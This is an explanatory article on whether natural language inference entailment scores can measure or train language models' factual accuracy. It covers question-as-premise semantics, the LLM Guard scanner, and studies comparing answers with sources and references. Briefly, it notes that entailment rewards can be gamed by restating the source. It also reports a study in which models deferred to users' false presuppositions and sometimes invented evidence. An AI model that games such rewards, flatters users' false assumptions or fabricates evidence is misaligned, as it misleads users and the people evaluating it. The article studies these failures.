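# Entailment scores as evidence of truth in evaluating and training language models

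## What is an entailment score, and why is it used to judge facts?

In natural language inference (NLI), a system takes one text, the premise, as true and labels how a second text, the hypothesis, relates to it. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the two conflict, and neutral otherwise. For example, if the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field," then "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction. These examples come from the instructions for the crowd workers who wrote the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), a collection of about 570,000 such pairs described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015).

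An NLI model is a program that has learned the task from pairs like these, and its entailment score is the probability it gives to the label "entailment". Researchers now use that score to check what language models write, often under the name "factuality", and some also use it to train the models. The score measures a relation between two texts, and how well it can serve these uses depends on that.

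### What counts as entailment

*The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) defines a text as entailing a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Most later work builds on this definition. Logical entailment is stricter because it requires the hypothesis to be true in every circumstance in which the text is true.

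The pairs that Dagan and colleagues collected show the difference. In one, the text mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. He could in theory have survived until 1994, but the annotators marked the pair as entailment because the context makes 1993 so probable. In another, the text reports that the government "claims" two out of three Americans are fat, and the hypothesis is that two out of three Americans are fat. The annotators marked this pair as entailment too, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to infer truth from an entailment label, because the text only reports that the government made the claim.

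Annotators could also assume common knowledge, such as that a company has a chief executive, but not that Yahoo bought the firm Overture for $1.63 billion. Habits of conversation also affect judgments of entailment. "Jo ate some of the cake" suggests that Jo did not eat all of it, but a logician would call this pair of statements neutral because Jo may have eaten it all. Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, found that an NLI model built on BERT, a widely used language model from Google, reliably treated "some" as entailing "not all".

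In other ways, the working definition is stricter than logic. Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual Entailment*, point out that a self-contradictory text logically implies every statement, and that a few axioms can imply theorems no ordinary reader would foresee. They propose instead that a text entails a hypothesis when a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring the hypothesis from the text. They also distinguish inferring from believing. A reader can properly infer "The moon is made of cheese" from "The moon is made of green cheese" without believing either sentence. An NLI model is therefore correct to give this pair a high entailment score, even though both sentences are false.

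### How a model produces the score

The model learns from labels that people produced by taking the premise as true. Bowman and colleagues showed their workers a photograph's caption but not the photograph. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built a second large corpus, MultiNLI, in a similar way. They asked workers to write one sentence that is necessarily true or appropriate "whenever the premise is true", one that is necessarily false or inappropriate in that case, and one that is neither. About a fifth of the MultiNLI training pairs take their premises from fiction, by writers such as Agatha Christie and Isaac Asimov. Those premises describe events that never happened, but this doesn't make the labels any less valid.

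*BERT* (2018) describes a method that many NLI models use to compute the label. The model joins the premise and the hypothesis into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with a special classification token at the front and a separator between the two texts. From the first layer on, every token can draw on every other token in both texts. At the last layer, the classification token's position holds a list of numbers (768 in one common model size) that serves as a summary of the pair. A classification layer then multiplies that list by a table of learned weights to get three raw numbers, one for each label.

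A function called the softmax turns the raw numbers into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of all three:

$$P(\text{entailment} \mid \text{premise, hypothesis}) = \frac{e^{z_E}}{e^{z_E} + e^{z_N} + e^{z_C}}$$

Here $z_E$, $z_N$ and $z_C$ are the raw numbers for entailment, neutral and contradiction. If they are 1, 0 and −1, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the entailment score is 0.67. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still presents the same classification layer and softmax. The page for Hugging Face's *DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli*, an NLI model that anyone can download, shows the whole calculation in a few lines of code. In its example, the premise is a viewer's remark that a film was disappointing, the hypothesis is "The movie was good", and the program prints the three probabilities as percentages.

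Training raises the probability of whichever label the annotators chose, so a score of 0.67 is best understood as a rough forecast that annotators, given this premise and told to accept it, would choose "entailment". The 90% accuracy on the Hugging Face page also means agreement with annotators' labels. The vertical bar in the formula stands for "given", meaning that the score assumes the premise. Some knowledge of the world that the model picked up in training can affect the result, but no step of the calculation checks whether the premise is true.

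The three probabilities add up to one. A low entailment score can mean either that the premise conflicts with the hypothesis or that it does not address it, and the entailment score alone does not distinguish these two cases.

### Entailment, faithfulness, factuality and relevance

Suppose someone asks a language model when the Eiffel Tower was completed, and the model has to answer from this short invented note: "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris. Workers completed it in 1899." The date in the note is wrong, because the tower was completed in 1889. Here are four statements the model might produce, each with the label a perfect NLI model would give it when the note is the premise.

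| Statement | Label | Does the note support it? | Is it true? | Does it address the question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers completed the tower in the nineteenth century. | Entailment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Workers completed the tower in 1899. | Entailment | Yes | No | Yes |
| Workers completed the tower in 1889. | Contradiction | No | Yes | Yes |
| The tower stands in Paris. | Entailment | Yes | Yes | No |

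A text is faithful if the source it was meant to be based on supports it, even if the source is wrong. It is factual if it is true, regardless of what any source says, and relevant if it addresses the question asked. In the table, the entailment label matches faithfulness in every row because the premise happens to be the source the answer was meant to be based on. The label disagrees with factuality in two of the four rows, and the only statement with a low score is the correct date.

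Entailment is more general than faithfulness because it can hold between any two texts. If we replace the note with a guidebook that has the right date, the labels for "1899" and "1889" switch, even though nothing about the tower has changed.

Qi, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation*, illustrate the same difference between faithfulness and truth with a news item that gives the title of a Taylor Swift album as "1988". A summary that repeats the mistake is faithful to the news item but false, and correcting the title to "1989" would make it true but unfaithful. They add that researchers often use the two terms interchangeably.

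### Why the method came in through summarisation

The confusion is partly historical. NLI came into use for evaluating generated text largely through summarisation, where the difference between faithfulness and factuality matters least. A summary is supposed to report what a document contains, so evaluators can check it against the document without looking anything else up.

*Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that everything in a summary should follow from its source. Human raters marked each summary sentence as correct or incorrect, based on whether it was "correct given the information in the article". Under that rule, a neutral sentence is also an error, because the summariser has added something not in the article. The rule makes sense for summaries, but the paper calls the failures "factual errors", and that term is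 easy to carry over to settings where no one has vouched for the source.

Early results were weak. Falke and colleagues used entailment scores to choose among alternative summaries of news articles. In a validation sample where each article had at least one correct and one incorrect summary, the original ranking put an incorrect one first 42.1% of the time, and the best NLI model reduced this to 28.0%. On new test articles, a different NLI model raised the share of incorrect summaries from 26% to 29%. Later models did better, and *TRUE* (2022), which compared automatic measures on 11 datasets, recommended large NLI models as a starting point for checking "factual consistency", along with methods that generate questions and compare the answers.

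*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) provides the most useful early evidence on truth, because it reports separate human judgements of faithfulness and factuality. The study used 500 BBC articles, each with one-sentence summaries by four systems and by the journalist. Annotators first marked any words that the article did not support. If a system's summary contained such words, annotators then used Wikipedia and web search to judge whether the summary was true. The entailment score had a rank correlation of 0.431 with the faithfulness judgements and 0.264 with the factuality judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none. Both correlations were higher than those of every other automatic measure tested, including ROUGE, the usual count of words shared with a reference summary, whose best figures were 0.197 and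 0.125. The entailment score therefore gave some information about truth, but less than it gave about faithfulness.

Any information the entailment score carried about truth may be partly due to the systems of the time. More than 90% of the material they added from outside the article was false, so lack of support was a good sign of error. A system with more factual knowledge will presumably add more true material, making lack of support a weaker sign of error. The journalists' summaries support this. In 76.9% of them, all three annotators marked at least one word as lacking support in the article, often because the journalist had supplied background from memory. The NLI model labelled 32.8% of the journalists' summaries as entailment, against 41.8% for the best of the four systems. This difference probably doesn't mean that the journalists' summaries were less accurate, although Maynez and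 colleagues presumed those summaries to be factual and did not have them checked.

### The pairings in use

Nothing in the calculation ties the premise to a source document. Zha, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks*, apply one model of this general kind to fact verification, question answering, paraphrase detection and the checking of summaries, and change only what goes into the two slots. Six pairings matter for judging what language models write, with the premise first in each except where noted:

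- Source to summary: the document, then the summary or one of its sentences.
- Evidence to claim: a passage from a search engine or an encyclopedia, then an atomic claim, meaning a single piece of information split out of a longer answer.
- Answer to reference answer: the model's answer and an answer that someone has approved, in either order or both.
- Explanation to answer: the model's stated reasoning, then its final answer.
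- Answer to answer: two answers that one model gave to the same question, as a test of self-consistency.
- Question to answer: the user's question, then the model's answer.

The last pairing departs furthest from the original design, because a question normally asserts very little for an answer to follow from. Dagan and colleagues avoided this problem when they drew on question answering. For "Who painted 'The Scream'?", they turned the question and its candidate answer into the hypothesis "Edvard Munch painted 'The Scream'" and used a news sentence as the premise. Zha and colleagues also use a passage as the premise and combine the question and candidate answer in the hypothesis.

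### From measuring to training

Researchers are tempted to train models on entailment scores because a program can compute them without human help. Maynez and colleagues mention earlier work that trained summarisers to earn high entailment scores but did not test whether the summaries became more faithful. They also warn that the measure is easy to game, since a document always entails its own first sentence.

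In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a reward, which is a number rating how good it is, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. An entailment score used as a reward is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the property the developers want.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt. Training makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those with rewards below it less likely. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

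A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. A person can choose the better answer, or a program can choose it by comparing the two answers' entailment scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on such pairs without a separate model to predict rewards. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and limits how far the model drifts from a frozen copy of the original.

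Self-alignment means training a model on labels or rewards that come from its own outputs or judgements, with little or no human labelling. For example, a developer might sample ten answers to a question from the model, mark one that agrees with most of the others as the preferred answer in a preference pair, and train the model on that pair with DPO.

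## What does the score measure when the question is the premise?

When the premise is a user's question and the hypothesis is a model's answer, the entailment score measures how far the answer repeats what the question assumes. A perfect NLI model would label both a right and a wrong answer to the same question "neutral". This follows from what questions mean, which linguists and philosophers have described in some detail.

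### Questions as sets of possible answers

An NLI model treats its premise as true, but a question is neither true nor false, so we first need to decide what information it carries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* article describes several theories, most of which define a question by its answers. Hamblin (1973) proposed that a question sets up a choice between propositions, which are the contents of statements and can be true or false. The question's meaning is the set of propositions that count as possible answers, whether or not they are true. "What is the capital of Australia?" stands for a set that contains the proposition that Canberra is the capital, the proposition that Sydney is, and so on for other cities.

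It helps to picture each proposition as the set of possible situations in which it is true. One proposition then logically entails another if its set lies inside the other's. Suppose a question $Q$ has the possible answers $A_1, A_2, \dots, A_n$. Someone who asks it sincerely assumes that at least one of them is true, but not that any particular one is. The question therefore commits the asker only to the union of the answers, meaning all the situations in which some answer or other is true. A hypothesis $H$ follows from the question if it holds throughout that union:

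$$Q \text{ entails } H \iff A_1 \cup A_2 \cup \dots \cup A_n \subseteq H \iff A_i \subseteq H \text{ for every } i$$

A question entails a statement only if every possible answer entails it. The question about Australia's capital doesn't entail that Canberra is the capital, because another possible answer, Sydney, doesn't entail it. More generally, an answer that tells the asker something new excludes some situation that the question left open. One of the possible answers is true in that situation, so that answer doesn't entail the new information. An informative answer therefore never follows from the question alone.

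A question entails only its presuppositions and their consequences. In 1976, Belnap and Steel defined a presupposition of a question as a statement that must be true if the question is to have a true answer, which is the same condition as in the formula.

Similarly, a statement contradicts the question only if it contradicts every possible answer, which means that it denies something the question presupposes. Belnap and Steel called such a reply a corrective answer and did not count it among the question's direct answers. All other statements are neutral.

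Karttunen proposed in 1977 that a question picks out only its true answers in a given situation, and Groenendijk and Stokhof proposed in 1984 that it picks out the one true and complete answer. On either theory, "What is the capital of Australia?" picks out, in the real world, the proposition that Canberra is the capital. One could then argue that the question entails this proposition after all, but a reader can get from one to the other only by already knowing which city is the capital. An NLI model would have to supply this knowledge from its own memory, and the premise would contribute nothing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the difference between Hamblin's theory and Karttunen's is inessential, because the set of all possible answers determines the question's meaning in both.

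Theorists also disagree about what counts as a possible answer. Hamblin and Karttunen accept "Paul is coming" as an answer to "Who is coming for dinner tonight?", but not "Some girls from my class are coming" or "I don't know". This disagreement doesn't affect the argument, because any theory that gives a question competing answers leads to the same result. "I don't know" neither follows from the question nor conflicts with it, so an honest admission of ignorance gets the same neutral label as a correct answer and a confident mistake.

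### The capital of Australia

Here are four replies to "What is the capital of Australia?" The labels follow from the definitions above, not from a model's output.

| Reply | Label with the question as premise | Is it true? | Does it answer the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is Canberra. | Neutral | Yes | Yes |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney. | Neutral | No | Yes |
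| Australia has a capital. | Entailment | Yes | No |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. | Neutral | Yes | No |

The only reply that earns a high entailment score tells the asker nothing. Canberra, Sydney and a remark about the Eiffel Tower all get the same label, so here the label tracks neither factuality nor relevance. A real NLI model might still score Canberra above Sydney because the true sentence appeared more often in its training data, but that would be an effect of the hypothesis, not the premise.

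The same is true of yes/no questions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, the possible answers to "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" are that there was and that there was not. Both answers are neutral with respect to the question. The question entails that the meeting took place and contradicts "The meeting did not take place."

Whether the asker knows the answer makes no difference to the score. The philosopher John Searle distinguished real questions, which request information, from exam questions, which request a display of knowledge. Most AI benchmarks use exam questions, and their writers have an answer key, but the NLI model receives only the question's wording, which does not include the key.

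A one-word answer such as "Canberra" is not a statement on its own, so it can't be true or false or follow from anything. In Krifka's 2001 theory, a question contains a kind of template, here "*x* is the capital of Australia", and a short answer fills the gap. The question then helps to state the hypothesis, as in Dagan and colleagues' example of "The Scream", but does not support it.

### Questions with false presuppositions

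With the Australian question, the label gives no information about truth. For other questions, the label can favor a false claim. Every direct answer to "In what year did Einstein fail mathematics?" has the form "Einstein failed mathematics in year *x*", so the question entails that he failed it at some point, which is a myth. Again, the labels come from the analysis, not from a model.

| Reply | Label with the question as premise | Is it true? |
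|---|---|---|
| Einstein failed mathematics at some point. | Entailment | No |
| Einstein failed mathematics in 1894. | Neutral | No |
| Einstein never failed mathematics. | Contradiction | Yes |

The only true reply, the one a well-informed teacher would give, gets the worst label. A system that rewards entailment would score the bare repetition of the myth highest, and a system that only penalises contradiction would still score the invented year above the correction.

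Questions that begin with "why" presuppose even more. According to Bromberger's 1966 account, "Why is it the case that *p*?" presupposes *p*. "Why did Einstein fail mathematics?" therefore entails the whole myth and leaves only the reason for the answer to supply.

In 1980, van Fraassen analysed an answer to a why-question as three claims joined together: that the thing happened, that the relevant alternatives did not, and some further claim offered as the reason. Suppose a user asks why birds in the northern hemisphere fly south for the winter when mammals and reptiles do not. If the answer begins by restating this, the question entails the model's first sentence. The reason, which is the part the user wanted, is neutral whether it is right or wrong. If a program scores each sentence and takes the average, an answer padded with restatement will score higher than a direct one.

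### How NLI models treat questions

The labels so far are those an ideal NLI model would give. In 2020, Jeretič and colleagues tested how close real models came to this ideal. Their dataset, IMPPRES, contains about 25,500 sentence pairs, which a program generated from templates written by linguists. The three models they tested were all trained on MultiNLI: one built on BERT, an older neural network called InferSent, and a "bag of words" model that ignores word order.

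Their second experiment covered eight kinds of expression that trigger presuppositions, such as the possessive in "Jo's cat yawned", which presupposes that Jo has a cat. The templates also placed each trigger inside a negation, a statement of possibility, a conditional and a question. Presuppositions normally survive in all of these, while ordinary entailments do not. "Did Jo's cat yawn?" still presupposes that Jo has a cat but does not entail that the cat yawned.

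A model could get the presupposition right by accident, for instance by treating a question as a statement. Jeretič and colleagues therefore counted a result only if the model had passed two checks on the same set of sentences. It had to classify the question as not entailing the plain statement, and to identify the presupposition when the trigger appeared in a plain statement. The first row below reports one of these checks, and the other rows cover only the cases that passed both.

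| Hypothesis, with "Did Jo's cat yawn?" as premise | Correct label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jo's cat yawned. | Neutral | BERT was right most of the time; the other two models were at or below chance |
| Jo has a cat. | Entailment | BERT was right at least 80% of the time and the bag of words at least 90%; InferSent rarely was |
| Jo doesn't have a cat. | Contradiction | Only BERT was reliable, at over 90% |
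| Amy has a cat. | Neutral | No model was reliably above chance |

The 80% and 90% figures are lower bounds that held for questions and the other three settings. The bag-of-words result is less impressive than it looks, because a model that scores at or below chance (one in three) on the first row has few cases left to count after the checks.

BERT's results mostly match the analysis. It classified the presupposition as following from the question and the presupposition's denial as contradicting the question, which is the Einstein pattern on a small scale. But it could not reliably recognise "Amy has a cat" as neutral, when that statement shared most of its words with the presupposition. This matters because almost every useful answer to a question is neutral with respect to it, so a high entailment score for an answer might reflect only shared vocabulary.

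This ability is very unlikely to have come from the NLI training pairs. When three experts examined 200 pairs from MultiNLI, at least two of them agreed on a presupposition in only eight, and just one pair was of a kind that IMPPRES tests. Jeretič and colleagues suggest that BERT learned the pattern earlier, from the ordinary text Google first trained it on.

These results are from 2020, and the models are now of historical interest. In *PUB*, Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues (2024) tested larger language models on presupposition with 1,800 items from IMPPRES and a similar dataset called NOPE. This was one of 14 tasks on which they compared versions of T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 with human volunteers, and the humans did noticeably better across the benchmark as a whole. They also cite Kabbara and Cheung (2022), who found that models similar to BERT relied on particular words and sentence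 structures instead of reasoning about what a speaker assumes.

Current models are presumably much better at recognising presuppositions, but that would not make the question a better premise. The better a model recognises them, the more reliably it will mark the correction of a false one as a contradiction.

### A published tool that compares prompt and output

LLM Guard is an open-source toolkit from the security company Protect AI that checks a language model's inputs and outputs. One of its components passes the user's prompt and the model's output to an NLI model and uses the score to flag outputs as "contradictory". The documentation, *Factual Consistency Scanner*, presents this component as a way to ensure the "consistency and correctness" of outputs, and warns against outputs that contradict "the given inputs or established facts". But the component compares the output only with the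 prompt, so it can check the output against established facts only if the user included them in the prompt.

The component was called the "Refutation" scanner until version 0.3.0, in October 2023, when the developers renamed it "to better reflect its purpose", according to Protect AI's *Changelog*. The old name was more accurate, because refutation is roughly what a contradiction score can detect, while "Factual consistency" suggests a comparison with facts.

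The documentation doesn't specify which of the two texts is the premise. It is also unclear about the threshold. The example code sets `minimum_score` to 0.7, and the name suggests a level of entailment that an output has to reach, but the accompanying text describes outputs that cross the threshold as contradictory.

Suppose first that the prompt is the premise. If 0.7 is the minimum entailment score, a scanner with an ideal model would flag both Canberra and Sydney but pass "Australia has a capital". If 0.7 is the maximum contradiction score, the scanner would pass both cities and flag the correction about Einstein.

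The order can also be reversed, so that the output is the premise and the question is the hypothesis. It is hard to predict what a real model would do then, because the hypotheses in NLI training pairs are mostly statements. But a more recent theory, inquisitive semantics, gives the comparison a clear meaning. It treats a response as a proper answer if it resolves the issue the question raises, and we can say that a statement entails a question when it resolves that issue. "Canberra" and "Sydney" both resolve the Australian question, while "Australia has a capital" does not. The invented year resolves the question about Einstein, and the correction still conflicts with what that question presupposes. Reversing the order therefore brings the score closer to measuring relevance but no closer to measuring truth.

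LLM Guard also has a separate component for relevance. According to Protect AI's *Relevance Scanner*, this component converts the prompt and the output into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how similar the lists are. In the document's example, the scanner rejects a sentence about the Eiffel Tower given in response to a question about what mitochondria do.

The toolkit's developers have archived the code and stopped maintaining it, according to Cankurt's *LLM Guard*, a product review updated in October 2026. The last release was in May 2025.

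Few other tools document this pairing. Most of those that offer a similar check use a different premise:

- Guardrails AI's *Provenance NLI* (2024) tests generated text against passages that the developer provides.
- LangCheck, a library of evaluation measures, computes "factual consistency" from the output and a source text. Developers can supply the prompt as well, but it does not affect the score.
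- NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* describes one check that compares a response with a knowledge base and another that compares it with extra responses from the same model.
- Prediction Guard's *Factuality* describes a check of outputs "against the context of the prompts", which makes sense when the prompt includes a passage to answer from.

Published software rarely seems to use the question alone as the premise, although developers may well do so in evaluation scripts they never release.

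### What the comparison can still do

Many prompts state facts as well as asking a question. Such a prompt entails an answer if the facts rule out every other answer. For example, "The conference starts on Tuesday and lasts three days. On what day does it end?" entails that it ends on Thursday. In these cases the entailment score is useful because it measures whether the model has drawn the right conclusion from what the user supplied. The entailment depends on the stated facts, though, so the conclusion is only as reliable as they are.

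A contradiction score can be useful even when the prompt doesn't determine the correct answer. If a user writes that her daughter is allergic to peanuts and asks what to pack for lunch, an answer that begins "Since your daughter has no allergies" contains a serious error, and an NLI model can detect it without an outside source. People usually know their own circumstances better than a language model does. There is less reason to trust the prompt when they describe the wider world, as in the question about Einstein.

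The score may also reflect relevance. An ideal model would label all informative answers neutral, on topic or not, but real models give graded scores, which might be higher when the prompt and the answer share a subject. This is a conjecture, and even if it is right, embedding similarity of the kind LLM Guard uses measures relevance more directly. A score that responds to topic could also mislead an evaluator. If most of the wrong answers in a test set are off topic, the score will appear to track truth, and only a control test with on-topic wrong answers would expose the mistake.

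### Checking answers against claims of known truth

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) avoid the problem by leaving the user's query out of the comparison. They began with about 13,000 claims whose truth other people had already assessed: 1,945 health claims, 693 scientific claims, and 10,418 claims from a game in which players wrote deceptive claims based on Wikipedia articles. Most were true or false, and a few were mixed.

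For each claim they used five queries that assume it more and more strongly. One of their false claims is that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile. The five queries about it do the following:

1. ask whether the claim is correct;
2. mention having heard it, and ask for more information;
3. call it widely accepted, and ask for further evidence;
4. refer to credible sources, and ask for help in writing an article that confirms it;
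5. demand a comprehensive report confirming it.

The language models under test answered these queries, and another language model, GPT-OSS 20B, judged whether each response agreed with the claim, disagreed with it or was neutral. This is an NLI task with the response as premise and the claim as hypothesis. The judge was warned that the texts might be false and instructed to disregard its own knowledge. In a separate step, a response counted as accurate if it agreed with a true claim, disagreed with a false one or was neutral about a mixed one.

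To check the judge, three people labelled 400 responses, and a majority agreed on 397 of them. Against the majority labels, the judge had an F1 score of 0.93. F1 combines the share of the judge's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds, and its maximum is 1. The score was 0.95 for agreement, 0.93 for disagreement and 0.80 for neutral responses, so the results for mixed claims are the least certain. Across the five kinds of query, it stayed between 0.88 and 0.97. A judge from a different model family relabelled some of the responses and agreed closely with the first judge.

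The table compares five models' accuracy on the neutral question with their accuracy on the demand for a report. All five ran in reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before they respond. The models date from 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones.

| Model | True claims, neutral question | True claims, demand | False claims, neutral question | False claims, demand |
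|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.8% | 81.2% | 78.8% | 29.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 66.9% | 87.2% | 78.9% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 68.6% | 75.0% | 79.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.3% | 89.0% | 84.7% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.3% | 91.4% | 84.0% | 58.8% |

As the queries became more insistent, the models agreed more often with whatever the user assumed, so accuracy rose for true claims and fell for false ones. Averaged over all five query types, models in reasoning mode failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims. Reasoning improved overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but it also made the models less likely to give a neutral response, so their mistakes were more decisive. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two of the models had supported false claims. In about 12% of these, the model had invented evidence, almost always when the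 user had asked for an article or a report.

Using the query as the premise would have hidden this problem. When a user demands a report confirming that the Sphinx lies east of the Nile, the query presupposes the claim, so a response that accepts the claim is consistent with the premise, while one that gives the Sphinx's real position contradicts it. The more the models deferred to users, the more consistent their responses would have appeared.

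The same figures give a rough idea of how far a contradiction score can be trusted when the prompt makes claims about the world. If 100 of 1,000 demands like those in the study assumed something false and the other 900 something true, Gemini 2.5 Pro would, at its measured rates, reject about 59 of the false claims and fail to agree with about 77 of the true ones. A scanner that perfectly detected contradictions of the prompt would flag all 59 correct rejections and at most 77 responses to true claims, since some of those responses would be neutral. At least 43% of the flagged responses would therefore be right. If the share of false assumptions rose from 10% to 13%, more than half of the flagged responses would be right.

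Real prompts may contain fewer false assumptions than that, and users state most of them less forcefully. Sathyanathan and colleagues generated most of their queries with a language model because they had no large public collection of real ones, so their data can't show how common such assumptions are. Unlike the prompt-based scanner, their method also requires someone to establish whether each claim is true before the test begins.

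## What does the score measure when the premise is a source or a reference answer?

If the premise is a passage that might contain the answer, the entailment score measures whether the passage supports the model's answer. If one of the two texts is an approved reference answer, the score measures whether the model's answer agrees with it. Either comparison can separate "Canberra" from "Sydney" when the passage or reference names Australia's capital, which the question alone does not. How well the score separates true answers from false ones depends on whether the passage or reference is correct.

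### Turning a question and an answer into a premise and a hypothesis

The answer "Ted Danson" is not a statement, and a sentence from the middle of an article often depends on the sentences around it. Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, dealt with both problems before testing for entailment. Their program works in four steps:

1. A question-answering model picks a few words from an article as its answer.
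2. A language model merges the question and the answer into a statement, which becomes the hypothesis.
3. Another language model rewrites the sentence that contained the answer so that it makes sense on its own. The rewritten sentence becomes the premise.
4. An NLI model computes the entailment score.

In their main example, the question is "Who plays the bad guy in the Good Place?" and the model correctly answers "Ted Danson". The second step turns the question and answer into the statement "Ted Danson plays the bad guy in The Good Place." The third step edits a sentence about a woman who wakes up in the afterlife, where Michael (Ted Danson) introduces her to a utopia he designed. It replaces "The series" with "The series The Good Place". The NLI model finds no entailment, so the program rejects the answer.

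The answer is true, but nothing in the premise shows that Michael is the bad guy. The rejection is a mistake if the only question is whether the answer is true, but it is right if the answer also needs evidence to support it. Chen, Choi and Durrett take the second view.

The same strictness is useful when a passage only looks relevant. SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, includes questions that the accompanying passage can't answer. One is "What naval base fell to the Normans?", but the passage describes the naval base Dyrrachium falling to the Byzantines. The question-answering model answered "Dyrrachium", and the NLI model rejected it. Across the dataset, an NLI model trained on MultiNLI rejected 78.5% of the answers to unanswerable questions and accepted 82.5% of the right answers to answerable ones.

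The two rewriting steps can go wrong. Chen, Choi and Durrett examined 300 mistakes made by their verifier, 100 from each of three datasets, and sorted them by cause. A mistake here means any disagreement with the dataset's own marking of the answer.

| Cause | Rejected, but marked right | Accepted, but marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the question and answer into a statement | 2 | 5 |
| Making the source sentence self-contained | 11 | 0 |
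| NLI model misjudged the pair | 109 | 26 |
| Passage does not support the answer | 67 | 0 |
| Support is elsewhere in the article | 31 | 0 |
| Approved answers were incomplete or wrong | 0 | 49 |
| Total | 220 | 80 |

Turning questions into statements caused 7 of the 300 mistakes and rewriting the source sentences caused 11, together 6%. These are shares of the mistakes, so they don't show how often either step fails overall. In 98 of the 220 rejections, as in the Ted Danson case, the answer was right but the premise lacked information needed to support it.

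A failed conversion can also make a wrong answer look good. For the question "How old is the vice president of the United States?", the question-answering model answered "Mike Pence", and the converter produced "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States." Articles of the time would have supported that statement, even though it does not give his age.

Some researchers join the question and the answer instead of converting them into a statement. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, found that this worked better for one training set because its automatically converted statements were so poor. A more capable language model wrote better statements, but they brought no further gain.

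Evaluators need to keep the question in the comparison, whichever method they choose. *Benchmarking Query-Conditioned Natural Language Inference* (Canby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Jack is working in the park" and "Jack is sleeping in the park". The two sentences conflict, but they agree as answers to "Where is Jack?". Here the question only determines which part of each text to compare, and the support still has to come from the premise.

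### Comparing an answer with a reference answer

Many test sets have no source passage, only a reference answer that a person wrote or approved. It is then not obvious whether the reference answer or the model's answer should be the premise, and the two directions measure different things. *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment* (Yao and Barbosa, 2024) uses both. One of its questions is where the television show *The Curse of Oak Island* is filmed, and the reference answer is "Oak Island". The last row below is an invented addition to the paper's example.

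| Model's answer | Does it entail the reference? | Does the reference entail it? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Oak Island, a small island off the coast of Nova Scotia, Canada | Yes | No | More informative |
| Oak Island | Yes | Yes | Equivalent |
| Nova Scotia, Canada | No | Yes | Less informative |
| Iceland | No | No | Wrong |

Their method accepts the first three categories. A program that looks for the exact words of the reference would reject "Nova Scotia, Canada", which many people would consider a fair answer. In another of their examples, the reference answer is that the body absorbs iron best in the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, and the model answered "the small intestine". The reference entails the model's answer but is not entailed by it, and a human judge had accepted the answer.

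When the reference answer is the premise, it entails any vaguer version of itself, so "somewhere on Earth" would pass as a correct answer to where a film was shot. Yao and Barbosa suggest giving less informative answers partial marks, based on how many reasoning steps separate them from the reference.

When the model's answer is the premise, the reference only has to follow from some part of it, and the rest goes unchecked. "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was founded in 1788" entails the reference answer "Canberra", although the date is wrong by more than a century. This may explain why, surprisingly, human judges in Yao and Barbosa's data were less likely to accept answers that were more informative than the reference than answers equivalent to it, on questions from the quiz dataset TriviaQA. Only 168 of 9,690 answers were more informative, though, so the result may not be reliable.

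Yao and Barbosa used GPT-3.5 both to convert the answers into statements and to test for entailment. The conversion was fairly stable, producing exactly the same statement 87% of the time on one dataset and 84% on the other when they repeated it with different random seeds. They then compared the entailment verdicts with human judgements of answers from five systems. On 3,020 questions from the NaturalQuestions dataset, the verdicts matched the human judgements for 88% to 93% of answers, depending on the system. Exact word matching matched them for 80% to 90% of answers, and a second human's judgements did so for about 96%.

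Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, tested a much smaller NLI model on 3,000 answers by five language models. The premise contained the question and the model's answer, and the hypothesis contained the question and the reference. Including the question lets the NLI model handle a reference that consists only of "yes". The entailment score agreed with human judges on 83.6% of the answers, the same rate as GPT-4o as a judge. Agreement rose to 84.5% when they added a check for whether the reference appeared word for word in the answer. The abstract gives 89.9%, but the detailed results do not support that figure. The better methods agreed with the human judges on over 90% of questions about Wikipedia articles and between 65% and 74% of questions from medical exams.

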